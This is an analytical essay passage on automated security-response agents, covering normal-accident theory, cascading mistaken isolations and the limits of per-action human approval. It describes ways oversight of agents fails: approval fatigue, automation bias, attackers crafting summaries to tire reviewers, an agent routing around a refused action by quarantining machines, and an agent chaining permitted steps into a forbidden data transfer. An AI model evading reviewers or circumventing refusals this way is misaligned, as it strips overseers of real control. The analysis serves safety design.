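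Hammar and colleagues give an example in which more information leads to a more precise response. Their model proposed isolating the machine when it was given only the logs of an attack that used a newly discovered vulnerability. When the system also looked up the vulnerability, the model proposed specific fixes instead. This example doesn't show how often agents choose milder actions. In the experiments, looking up outside information shortened the average recovery time only modestly, from 14.68 to 13.46, and the researchers didn't measure whether it reduced disruption.

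An agent has to investigate before it can choose the milder action, and the models in OpenSec often acted without investigating. Milder actions also depend more on a correct diagnosis. Restricting where an account can log in from won't help if the attacker is already on the payment server, and the models in *SecRespond* missed many of the ways an attacker could return. If the restriction prevented only 20% of the damage instead of 80%, disabling the account would become the better choice at a probability of about 55%.

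An agent can respond mildly without inventing actions, however. Defender can already "contain" a user without disabling the account, and a company could build and test the login restriction in advance. OpenAI recommends limiting automated response to containment actions that people have approved beforehand and that have clearly bounded effects. If the approved actions include mild ones as well as harsh ones, an agent can still fit its response to the case, and staff will know how to reverse it.

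## How one mistaken action spreads

Even a mild, reversible action that staff approved in advance can cause a large outage if something important depends on its target. The connections between the surrounding systems mostly determine how far the damage spreads. The best-known theory of accidents in closely connected systems comes from the study of nuclear plants and other hazardous industries.

### Perrow's normal accidents

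The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare. Such accidents require a system to have two properties at once.

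*Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Two unrelated office programs might both stop because they turn out to rely on the same expired certificate. *Tight coupling* means a failure in one part spreads to the next with little time to stop it. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes Perrow describing it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items." A company has almost no slack if it finishes its payroll calculations an hour before payday instead of three days early.

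Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. Perrow classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, so when two departments' plans conflict unexpectedly, people usually have weeks to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, the water arrives fast, but engineers already know where it will go. In a system with both properties, the failure spreads before people can understand an interaction they have never seen.

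Harmful interactions between a system's parts are hard to prepare for. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact and 161,700 groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all, and a dangerous one may appear only when a particular part is out for repair.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite this as an accident that happened because the operators followed their training.

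Perrow argued that each safety device added to prevent accidents is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. Dulac and colleagues describe one of his examples, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. Its builders had installed an extra piece of zirconium as a safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A response agent is also a safety device, and it is connected to far more of the system than the zirconium was.

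### Where the theory fits automated response

Interactive complexity describes company networks well. In the earlier payment system example, nobody had recorded that a program used an "administrator" account to process payments. A response agent also adds connections. Once an agent can read a laptop's logs and disable accounts, a misleading line in those logs can lock somebody out of the mail system. Before the agent was added, a log line could affect someone's mail access only if a person acted on it.

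The tight coupling is deliberate, because a slow response gives the attacker time. In Microsoft's QNET example, Defender took 128 seconds to isolate a machine, less time than most people would need to find out what the machine does.

But containment also loosens coupling, because isolating a machine cuts the path an attacker would use to reach the next one. The machine's legitimate users need the same path. Perrow's theory gives no general reason to prefer less containment, since letting an attacker move freely around a tightly coupled network is also dangerous.

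Perrow's theory of unexpected interactions fits the old quarantine outages poorly. Anyone who knew what svchost.exe did could have predicted that computers would fail without it, so McAfee's outage can be explained without the theory. The loss of the tool that administrators needed to undo the damage is closer to what Perrow had in mind.

Staff can often reconnect an isolated machine in minutes if they know which one, whereas nobody can restore a melted reactor core. Perrow also wrote mainly about accidental failures, but networks have attackers who search for interactions that the designers overlooked, so rare combinations may occur much more often than chance would suggest.

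### Three reasonable isolations that stop a database

Suppose a company keeps its orders in a database that runs on five servers, called nodes, each holding a full copy. The database accepts a change only if at least three nodes agree, which prevents two groups of nodes from recording contradictory orders. So it can lose two nodes and keep working, but it stops if it loses a third.

At 9 a.m., a response agent detects an administrator logging in to node A from an unfamiliar address and running an unfamiliar program. It estimates a 60% probability of an attack and isolates the node. It detects the same activity on node B at 11 a.m. and on node C at 1 p.m., and isolates those nodes too, which leaves the company unable to take orders. The administrator was a contractor following the careful practice of updating the nodes one at a time.

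The evidence was the same each time, but the third isolation had much higher stakes. Suppose that while the database still works, the costs are the same as for the office laptop in the earlier example ($200 for a wrongful isolation and $20,000 for a missed attacker), so the formula again gives a threshold of about 1%. Isolating node C also stops $300,000 of sales, which raises the threshold to about 94%. Even that is too low, because the formula assumes that containing a real attack costs nothing. Isolating node C stops the sales even if the attack is real, so with these figures no probability of an attack would justify the third isolation.

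An agent that treats each alert as a new case will miss this, and so will three agents that each handle one alert. An agent that remembers the earlier alerts could do even worse, because three similar logins in four hours look like an attacker moving through the database. It would become more confident that it was seeing an attack just as the database ran out of spare nodes.

The five copies prevent outages mainly when nodes fail independently. If each node had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, three or more would fail on the same day about once in 280 years. Here, one contractor's work set off the same alert on every node. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar case in aviation, where an airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the seals off all three oil plugs.

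According to a well-known analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident in Belgium, the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the schedule didn't know how their decisions would combine. Similarly, in the database example, the contractor and the agent each did something sensible without knowing about the other.

Perrow might not have called this a normal accident, because the database's administrators understand the majority rule. Only the agent cannot see the danger, and a limit that counts unavailable nodes would prevent the accident.

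### An agent that mistakes its own outage for an attack

In a harder case, an agent mistakenly isolates a monitoring server that collects logs from 200 other servers, because its constant connections to every machine resemble an attacker scanning the network. The logs from all 200 servers then stop arriving. Attackers often switch off logging to hide what they are doing, so the agent treats the missing logs as evidence that those servers are compromised too and starts isolating them.

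The agent's reasoning would be sound on a normal day. Suppose 1% of servers are compromised, attackers silence the logs on 30% of those, and 1% of healthy servers fall silent for ordinary reasons. The probability that a silent server is compromised is then

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 23%.

With the monitoring server offline, every server is silent whether or not an attacker has reached it. Silence is therefore no longer evidence of an attack, and the correct probability of compromise is still 1%. If the agent keeps using 23% and isolates any server above 10%, it will isolate all 200.

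The damage could also spread more gradually. When the agent isolates a server, other machines that rely on it start logging failed connections, and some of those logs may look suspicious. Let *r* be the average number of further isolations that each isolation provokes. If *r* is below 1, the chain eventually stops, after an average total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

If each isolation leads the agent to isolate *r* more machines on average, the expected total, including the first machine, is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the chain can continue until no machines remain. With an *r* of 2 and two minutes per round, the agent would have isolated 127 machines after 12 minutes. Tight coupling shortens the rounds, and interactive complexity makes *r* hard to estimate beforehand because it depends on connections that nobody has listed.

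Staff would struggle to interrupt the spread, since they probably use the same monitoring server to see what is happening. What they saw would also look just like a fast-moving attack.

A capable model that remembered isolating the monitoring server would probably work out why the logs had stopped, but this would be less likely if a separate session investigated each alert or if another vendor's product had isolated the server. A badly written fixed rule could get into the same loop, but an engineer could find it by reading the rule. Defender did something slightly similar in Prinos and Brush's lab, when leftover alerts led it to isolate machines too early.

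This can happen without any part breaking. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but the software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early.

### One misreading at a thousand organizations

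Mistakes can also spread between organizations whose only connection is the model they use. Suppose 1,000 organizations run response agents, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of a wrongful outage, for an average of one outage a day across the group. If the outages are independent, about 37% of days will have none, and a day with ten or more will come roughly once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 organizations use the same model and the same remote-support program. The program's maker releases an update that reads passwords from memory for a legitimate reason, and the model mistakes this for theft at every organization. If this happens on one day in a thousand, each organization still has a 0.1% daily risk, and the average is still one outage a day, but all 1,000 outages happen on the same day.

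The average leaves out most of the harm from a shared outage. If the agent's vendor can help 20 customers a day, it can handle independent outages as they come, but some customers in the shared outage would wait 50 days. Customers also lose their alternatives. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another hospital, unless the other one uses the same agent and is down too.

No single customer could detect the problem from its own records, because its risk is 0.1% a day whether failures are shared or independent. The vendor could easily miss it too, because a shared failure that happens on one day in a thousand has a 69% chance of not happening in a given year. The vendor could then truthfully report 365,000 customer-days without a wrongful outage, but this would be only 365 days' worth of evidence, because the customers would all fail on the same day.

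CrowdStrike's 2024 outage was also a simultaneous failure, but CrowdStrike released the faulty update itself and could have staged the release. In the remote-support example, the trigger is another company's update, and the agent's vendor hasn't changed anything. That other company may never have heard of the agent and has no reason to test the update against it. If it staged its release, the first few wrongful outages could serve as a warning.

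Nondeterminism helps, because agents that vary between runs won't all make the same choice, but many organizations can still fail on the same day. Let *t* be the share of days on which a misleading update arrives, and *q* the chance that the agent at any one organization then causes an outage. Each organization's daily risk is *t* × *q*. If misleading updates are rare, the correlation between outages at any two organizations is approximately *q*. With a *q* of 30%, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.3. On the day the update arrives, however, about 300 of the 1,000 organizations will still fail, nearly always between 270 and 330.

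Variation helps even less if the update sets off many alerts at each organization. If the agent judges 100 alerts separately, with a 2% chance of a wrongful containment each time, the chance of at least one is 87%.

Using different models should lower the correlation more, as long as they don't share the mistake. The five triage methods in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* all missed some of the same attacks but never all raised the same false alarm. If that held more widely, shared wrongful containments would be rarer than shared misses. One test of five methods can't establish that, especially since it didn't include a new update that confused them all.

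### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, large organizations had a series of outages within days of each other. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages*, lists Microsoft, Apple, several US banks, United Airlines, the air traffic system and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials and executives blamed some of the outages on organizations rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found. This makes them useful evidence about rushed defensive work, even though response agents didn't cause them.

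The clearest case is Bank of America, whose chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed the recent banking glitches to real-time security patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The scale of the work makes this plausible. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the bank had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

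Patching also caused the NSA's outage, though it is less clear that haste did. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that some systems had failed to come back up after patches related to PHP, a common programming language. The NSA itself referred to scheduled routine maintenance, according to *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (IANS, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, since patching is a kind of maintenance, but scheduled work doesn't suggest haste. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that nobody had yet said whether AI or a person had found the flaw being patched.

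Explanations for the outages at the other banks conflict. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the banks' outages and the NSA's. The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. But Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated that report misleading because it relied on three anonymous sources and contradicted official explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Crosscheck published this six days before Moynihan's comments, which strengthen the case that botched patches were linked to Bank of America's outage but don't settle whether they were linked to JPMorgan's.

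Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos, told Alspach in an interview that pre-emptive patching explained a lot of the recent disruption but not necessarily all of it (*Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be Fueling Outages*, 2026). That seems about right, although Levy sells security services and has an interest in how people understand the outages.

Microsoft's outage had a different cause and matches Perrow's theory more closely than any of the other outages. The company's final incident report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to a hidden Windows defect that affected only a configuration used by Exchange Online, its email service. Under heavy load, the defect made the gateway servers that handle incoming connections stop responding. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the defect to an update four months earlier.

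On November 12, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the service would normally have coped with all three at once. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the capacity reduction at 14%, which by itself would give each remaining gateway about 16% more work.

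A safety mechanism then made the failure worse. When gateways stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic to other gateways. According to CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, this overloaded servers that were still working, and users' devices complicated the recovery by repeatedly trying to reconnect. More than 80% of the affected gateways became unresponsive. Each failure caused more than one further failure, so *r*, as used in the monitoring example, was above 1.

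Traffic measurements in Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) show almost 18 hours of disruption. Microsoft's own times, as summarized in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, show nearly 24 hours. Releasing the July update to one group at a time probably wouldn't have prevented the outage unless the wait between groups had been long enough for the triggering combination of conditions to occur.

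Microsoft lists Defender among the disrupted services, though its summary doesn't describe how badly the outage affected Defender. An organization that had wrongly isolated a server that afternoon might have had trouble releasing it. Few customers would have guessed that undoing a containment could depend on the gateways for email.

The patching outages concern response agents less directly, because patching a server isn't containment. But they show how a shared threat can lead many organizations to make risky changes at the same time, even if they don't use the same software. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security staff don't always have time to test every update, because attackers can exploit known flaws. Response agents face the same pressure but have minutes to act instead of days. A widely reported new attack could lead many organizations to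 loosen their agents' limits in the same week.

Steinhauer also defends the haste, comparing it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. We can't judge from the outages whether the haste was worthwhile, because nobody knows how many attacks the patches prevented.

### High-reliability research and other tests of the theory

If Perrow is right, organizations that run complex, tightly coupled systems should eventually have serious accidents, however careful they are. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this by studying organizations that seemed to avoid such accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers called them *high-reliability organizations* and credited their safety record to agreement that safety comes first, training for emergencies, learning from near misses,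 and backups for equipment and people.

An example from Dulac and colleagues suggests a rule for response agents. They note that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing but can't order one. A company could similarly let any analyst stop an agent without asking a manager. Aborting a landing is nearly always the safe choice, but neither isolating a machine nor releasing it is. The comparison is therefore weaker for releasing a machine that the agent has isolated, because the machine may really be under attack.

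Dulac and colleagues doubt that this research refutes Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or divert aircraft. Response agents rarely have that kind of flexibility, so good training and a strong safety culture may achieve less for a security team than they did for the carriers.

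The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had strong reasons to be careful and plenty of money for backups, so this should have been a favorable case for the high-reliability view. But Sagan found a long series of near misses, some involving the safeguards, and concluded that Perrow's theory fit the evidence better.

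One near miss closely resembles the monitoring example. The US Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack or only a broken link. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base while carrying nuclear weapons. If it had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have expected in an attack.

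No accidental nuclear war happened, and people can read the near misses as repeated luck or as evidence that the system caught its mistakes each time. This leads to the complaint that Perrow's theory is hard to falsify. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for decades without a serious accident, a defender can reply that the accident hasn't happened yet, or that the system can't have been so tightly coupled after all. Dulac and colleagues' answer about air traffic control could look like the second reply, which would be empty if the only evidence of loose coupling were the lack of accidents. But they point to design features that anyone could have checked beforehand, such as the separation between aircraft.

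The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 1999 that the main terms in Perrow's theory are too poorly defined to measure. The theory gives no score for coupling and no expected number of accidents per year, so a company can't use it to calculate how likely its response agent is to cause an outage.

The theory could still make a testable prediction about response agents. Before deploying one, a company could rate each system by how many others depend on it, how well staff have documented those dependencies, and how long the others can run without it. If Perrow is right, mistaken containments of systems that rate badly on all three should disrupt other systems much more often than equally mistaken containments elsewhere. If they don't, the theory adds little here. The company would have to finalize the ratings before it saw any outages so that it couldn't adjust them to match the results.

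Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the safety of complex systems and one of Dulac's coauthors, objects mainly to Perrow's pessimism. She and her two coauthors accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, and that backups can make matters worse. But they argue that Perrow considered backups the only engineering remedy, when designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system, loosen the coupling or install interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous combination of actions. Designers can also prepare for accidents they haven't foreseen, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship without predicting why it might sink.

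Leveson's approach treats safety as a property of the whole system, so a perfectly reliable part can still contribute to an accident. In the database example, a more accurate response agent would make fewer mistaken isolations, but the company needs to specify that the database must keep three working nodes, however convincing the evidence about any one of them is. It can state and enforce that requirement without predicting the contractor, the unfamiliar address or the agent's reasoning.

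The monitoring example is harder to deal with in this way. The company could require staff to keep a second source of logs and forbid agents from counting missing logs as evidence while the monitoring server is offline. But someone has to think of these rules first, and Perrow's main point was that people often don't see the dangerous connection until after the accident. A general limit on how many machines an agent can isolate in an hour would stop the chain after a few machines, even if nobody understood why it started.

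## Whether a person approving each action is enough

A limit on isolations per hour stops a chain of mistakes only after it has started. Requiring a person to approve each response action before it runs, known as *per-action approval*, could stop the first mistake. Microsoft promises this for its Perception agents' high-impact actions, and security staff seem to want it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff, participants largely insisted on keeping a person in the loop. But they worried more about people relying too heavily on language models than about the models making things up.

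### What approval has to achieve

Approval prevents a wrongful containment only if the right person sees the request in time, has independent evidence, understands what the action will do and can refuse it. In the earlier example, somebody had labeled a payment system's account as an administrator's. If the agent asks to disable that account at 3:10 on a Sunday morning, all four conditions can fail.

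The approval request goes to the analyst on call, who may take half an hour to wake up and log in. The analyst can judge whether the logins look suspicious but doesn't know what the account is for. The person who does know works on the payments team and never sees the request.

The agent's summary lists the account as an administrator's. The analyst checks the identity service and finds the same wrong label, because the agent got it from there. The analyst therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on either the agent or the source of its mistake. A list of the programs that had used the account in the past month would have revealed the error.

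The request includes nothing about payments. OpenAI advises showing reviewers an action's effect and the resource it affects, but software can't display a dependency that nobody has recorded. Approval prompts may also leave out effects that software could work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command instead of its effect on the files.

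Finally, the analyst may not feel free to reject an action. An analyst who rejects the response to a real attack has personally overruled the security system, whereas approving an agent's mistaken recommendation is easier to defend afterwards. A refusal also has to cover other routes to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without the second option, the agent might respond to a refusal by quarantining the account's two machines instead.

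### Two hundred requests in ten minutes

Suppose that within ten minutes an agent asks to isolate 200 servers, as it might during a real outbreak or after wrongly isolating the monitoring server. If each review takes two minutes, one approver needs six hours and 40 minutes to review them all. If the requests are evenly spaced, the approver will have finished only four or five when the last one arrives. The phishing campaign that Microsoft timed at 85 minutes would be over by the time the approver had made 42 decisions.

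More approvers would help, but the company would need 30 to decide every request within five minutes of its arrival, and 40 to avoid a queue.

A quiet day looks completely different. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, treats human review as a queue and uses a standard formula for the average wait. For one approver, the formula reduces to

average wait = *ρ* / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *λ* is the number of requests arriving per minute, *μ* is the number the approver can decide per minute, and *ρ* is *λ*/*μ*. The first three rows of the table use this formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary around two minutes. The last row comes from the evenly spaced burst.

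| Requests | Work arriving, as a share of one approver's capacity | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in eight hours | 8% | 11 seconds |
| 200 in eight hours | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 228 in eight hours | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 200 in ten minutes | 4,000% | 3 hours 14 minutes |

A company that tried out approval during a quiet month would reasonably conclude that it worked. It would also have little warning before delays grew, since the table shows that the wait nearly quadruples when requests rise from 200 a day to 228.

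Two minutes is probably an underestimate. In the user study for *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool that gives analysts context about intrusion alerts, participants took an average of 142 to 187 seconds per alert, depending on the help they had. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in a university's SOC, measured a median of 11.5 minutes from giving a ticket to an AI assistant to closing it. That includes interruptions and the final report, but at that pace 200 requests would take 38 hours.

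The approver could also hurry. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how, when other tasks are waiting, every extra minute spent checking one AI draft delays all of them. An approver who had to clear 200 requests in an hour would have 18 seconds for each. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how people decide when they see only a short description of an agent's proposed action. The median decision took 16 seconds, and participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

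Someone also has to choose what happens when nobody answers an approval request in time. SARC requires the system to deny the action, and its worked example is a purchase order of at least €50,000 that lapses after ten minutes. Delaying a purchase usually does little harm, but failing to isolate a machine during a real attack leaves the attacker free to continue. Neither default is safe for every machine, so it would make sense to isolate an office laptop when the time runs out but leave a payment server connected.

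### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Even approvers who have enough time may not review each action carefully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would have approved 97% of the requests if only 3% were harmful. More worryingly, users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, an effect called *approval fatigue*.

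Other evidence suggests that people often give up on reviewing. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* attributed this to time pressure, tiredness or too much information. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of damaged files, and in 80 of those the agent had been running with automatic approval. Some users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Because all 290 reports involve damage, they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

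Human-factors researchers studied similar problems long before language models. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people supervise automated systems and finds that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for most SOC analysts. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites the same review as showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

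The effort it takes to reject an action also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A security product would create the same imbalance if it let people approve an action with one click but required a written reason to reject one.

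If attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a capacity of *C* reviews and then tires. After *ℓ* reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward. Turan combined this reviewer with a language model that scored the risk of 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that the model scored as riskiest let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of them ran without review.

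Under the same formula, the approver would have caught about 38% of the wrongful requests in the burst of 200 isolation requests. Turan assumed the shape of this curve instead of measuring it in people, and the simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, so the percentages mean little for a real team. The downward trend is more believable because it requires only that tired people miss more.

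A company can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known errors among the agent's requests, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If reviewers approve 8 of 20 planted errors, the company can estimate that they miss between about 19% and 64% of such errors. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject the assumption that reviewers catch nearly every error. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not giving the job to anyone who benefits from approvals.

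### What happens when analysts judge an agent's verdicts

The best experiment on security analysts comes from Microsoft, which sells the agent it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups. Each analyst classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, a control group worked without them, and the third was used to test the effect of sorting the queue. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono gave each analyst who saw its verdicts two false ones with plausible justifications, one labeling a harmless email malicious and the other labeling a malicious email harmless.

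Analysts who saw the false "malicious" verdict accepted it 54% of the time. In the control group, 48% judged the same kind of email malicious without seeing a verdict. Bono concludes that analysts weren't rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. That is a fair reading, but the trial had just over 50 analysts in each group and one such email per analyst, so it could have missed a difference of 20 points. The false "harmless" verdicts had a much clearer effect. Analysts who saw them missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group.

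For containment, the analysts' agreement with 54% of the agent's wrong accusations matters more than the comparison with the control group. Canale's comparison left out such mistakes by human reviewers. The scoring probably contributed to the analysts' mistakes. They earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one, so answering "malicious" earned more points on average whenever the probability that an email was malicious was above 20%. Real analysts have a similar incentive if their employer blames them more for missed attacks than for disruption.

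Suppose these rates applied to isolation requests. Bono reports that the agent's precision was around 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements, so of 100 requests, 80 would be right and 20 wrong. Analysts accepted 88% of the right "malicious" verdicts. They would therefore approve about 70 right isolations and 11 wrong ones, and refuse ten right ones and nine wrong ones. At the earlier invented prices for an office laptop, refusing the nine wrong isolations would save about $1,800, while refusing the ten right ones would cost about $190,000. Requiring approval would roughly break even on a payment server, where each kind of mistake costs $300,000. The calculation leaves out delay, which would make approval look worse, and further investigation of the refused requests, which would make it look better.

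Reviewers looked better in the university field study. Its AI assistant could investigate alerts but couldn't change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets and kept its verdict on 67% of the tickets. On 34 tickets they deleted its recommended action and filed a report recommending none, often keeping the rest of its text. They never added or escalated an action.

Much of this disagreement came from local knowledge. The analysts closed as harmless fifteen alerts that the assistant had called uncertain and that all involved the same kind of web tunnel. Such tunnels look odd on most company networks but are common among students. One analyst also caught an invented web address by asking the assistant where it had come from. But the analysts were volunteers who chose their own tickets and used an experimental tool at their own risk, and they may become less cautious if their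 employer officially adopts it. Nobody independently checked whether their corrections were right.

How an agent presents its recommendation also affects how well people judge it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with an AI recommendation. Their accuracy was 65% with only a confidence level, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when they could see what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence level and an explanation they could open. Participants decided fastest with the written explanation alone, and novices tended to trust it too much. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 96 decisions per style, but a fluent explanation seems a poor basis for approval.

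### Summaries and single actions

A more basic weakness of a written explanation is that it usually comes from the agent that may have made the mistake. If the agent misread a log, its summary will probably repeat the misreading clearly. An attacker can exploit this weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

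Independent evidence can be simple. At first, the university's assistant reported its search results as text. The results were correct, but the analysts wouldn't rely on them and used the assistant on only three tickets in four weeks. The researchers then had ordinary software attach a screenshot of each source, which the language model couldn't fabricate, and the analysts used the assistant on 105 tickets over the next two months. A screenshot proves what the source showed, but the source can still be wrong, as the label on the payment account was.

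The other weakness is that a request for one action doesn't show its combined effect with earlier ones, as with the third database node. In an accounting example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier.

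To find out what helps, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and collected 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
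| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, though it took time. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference from the full log could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, participants with no other work to do approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a 20-minute session. Professional reviewers might do better, or worse if they see an unsafe request only once a month.

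The sentence on the best screen came from software that recorded what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues also tested that software without any people. When it blocked every action that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess, two small models completed 13 violations in 240 runs under attack, down from 110. The blocking also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed from 214 to 206 of 240. When part of the record was missing, the share of multi-step violations the software detected fell from 86% to 64%.

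### Green's critique and the case for approval

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, such as the risk scores some US judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty systems seem safe and by shifting blame from the officials who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

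The first objection applies less strongly to security, because analysts can check many of the agent's claims, such as which program ran on a server. A judge can't check a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime in the same way. The second objection may apply more strongly, because a company might let an agent disable any account on the grounds that somebody will approve each request, and then blame the analyst who approved the wrong one at 3 a.m.

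Green would require agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. A company could similarly test whether its analysts catch planted errors before it gives an agent wider permissions.

Approval is most likely to pass such a test when the action is rare, slow and irreversible, and the reviewer has separate evidence. Wiping a server after a ransomware attack is one example. It might happen twice a year, so nobody approves it out of habit. Once the server is offline, waiting an hour does little harm, but wiping it too early permanently destroys evidence. The reviewer can open the disk copy and the backup to confirm they work.

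Per-action approval suits recovery better than most containment. Isolating a laptop, for example, is common, urgent and easy to reverse, unlike recovery. Payment servers are an exception, because requests to isolate them should be rare and a mistake does enough damage to justify waking someone on the payments team for approval.

### Batches, plans, second approvers and cancellation

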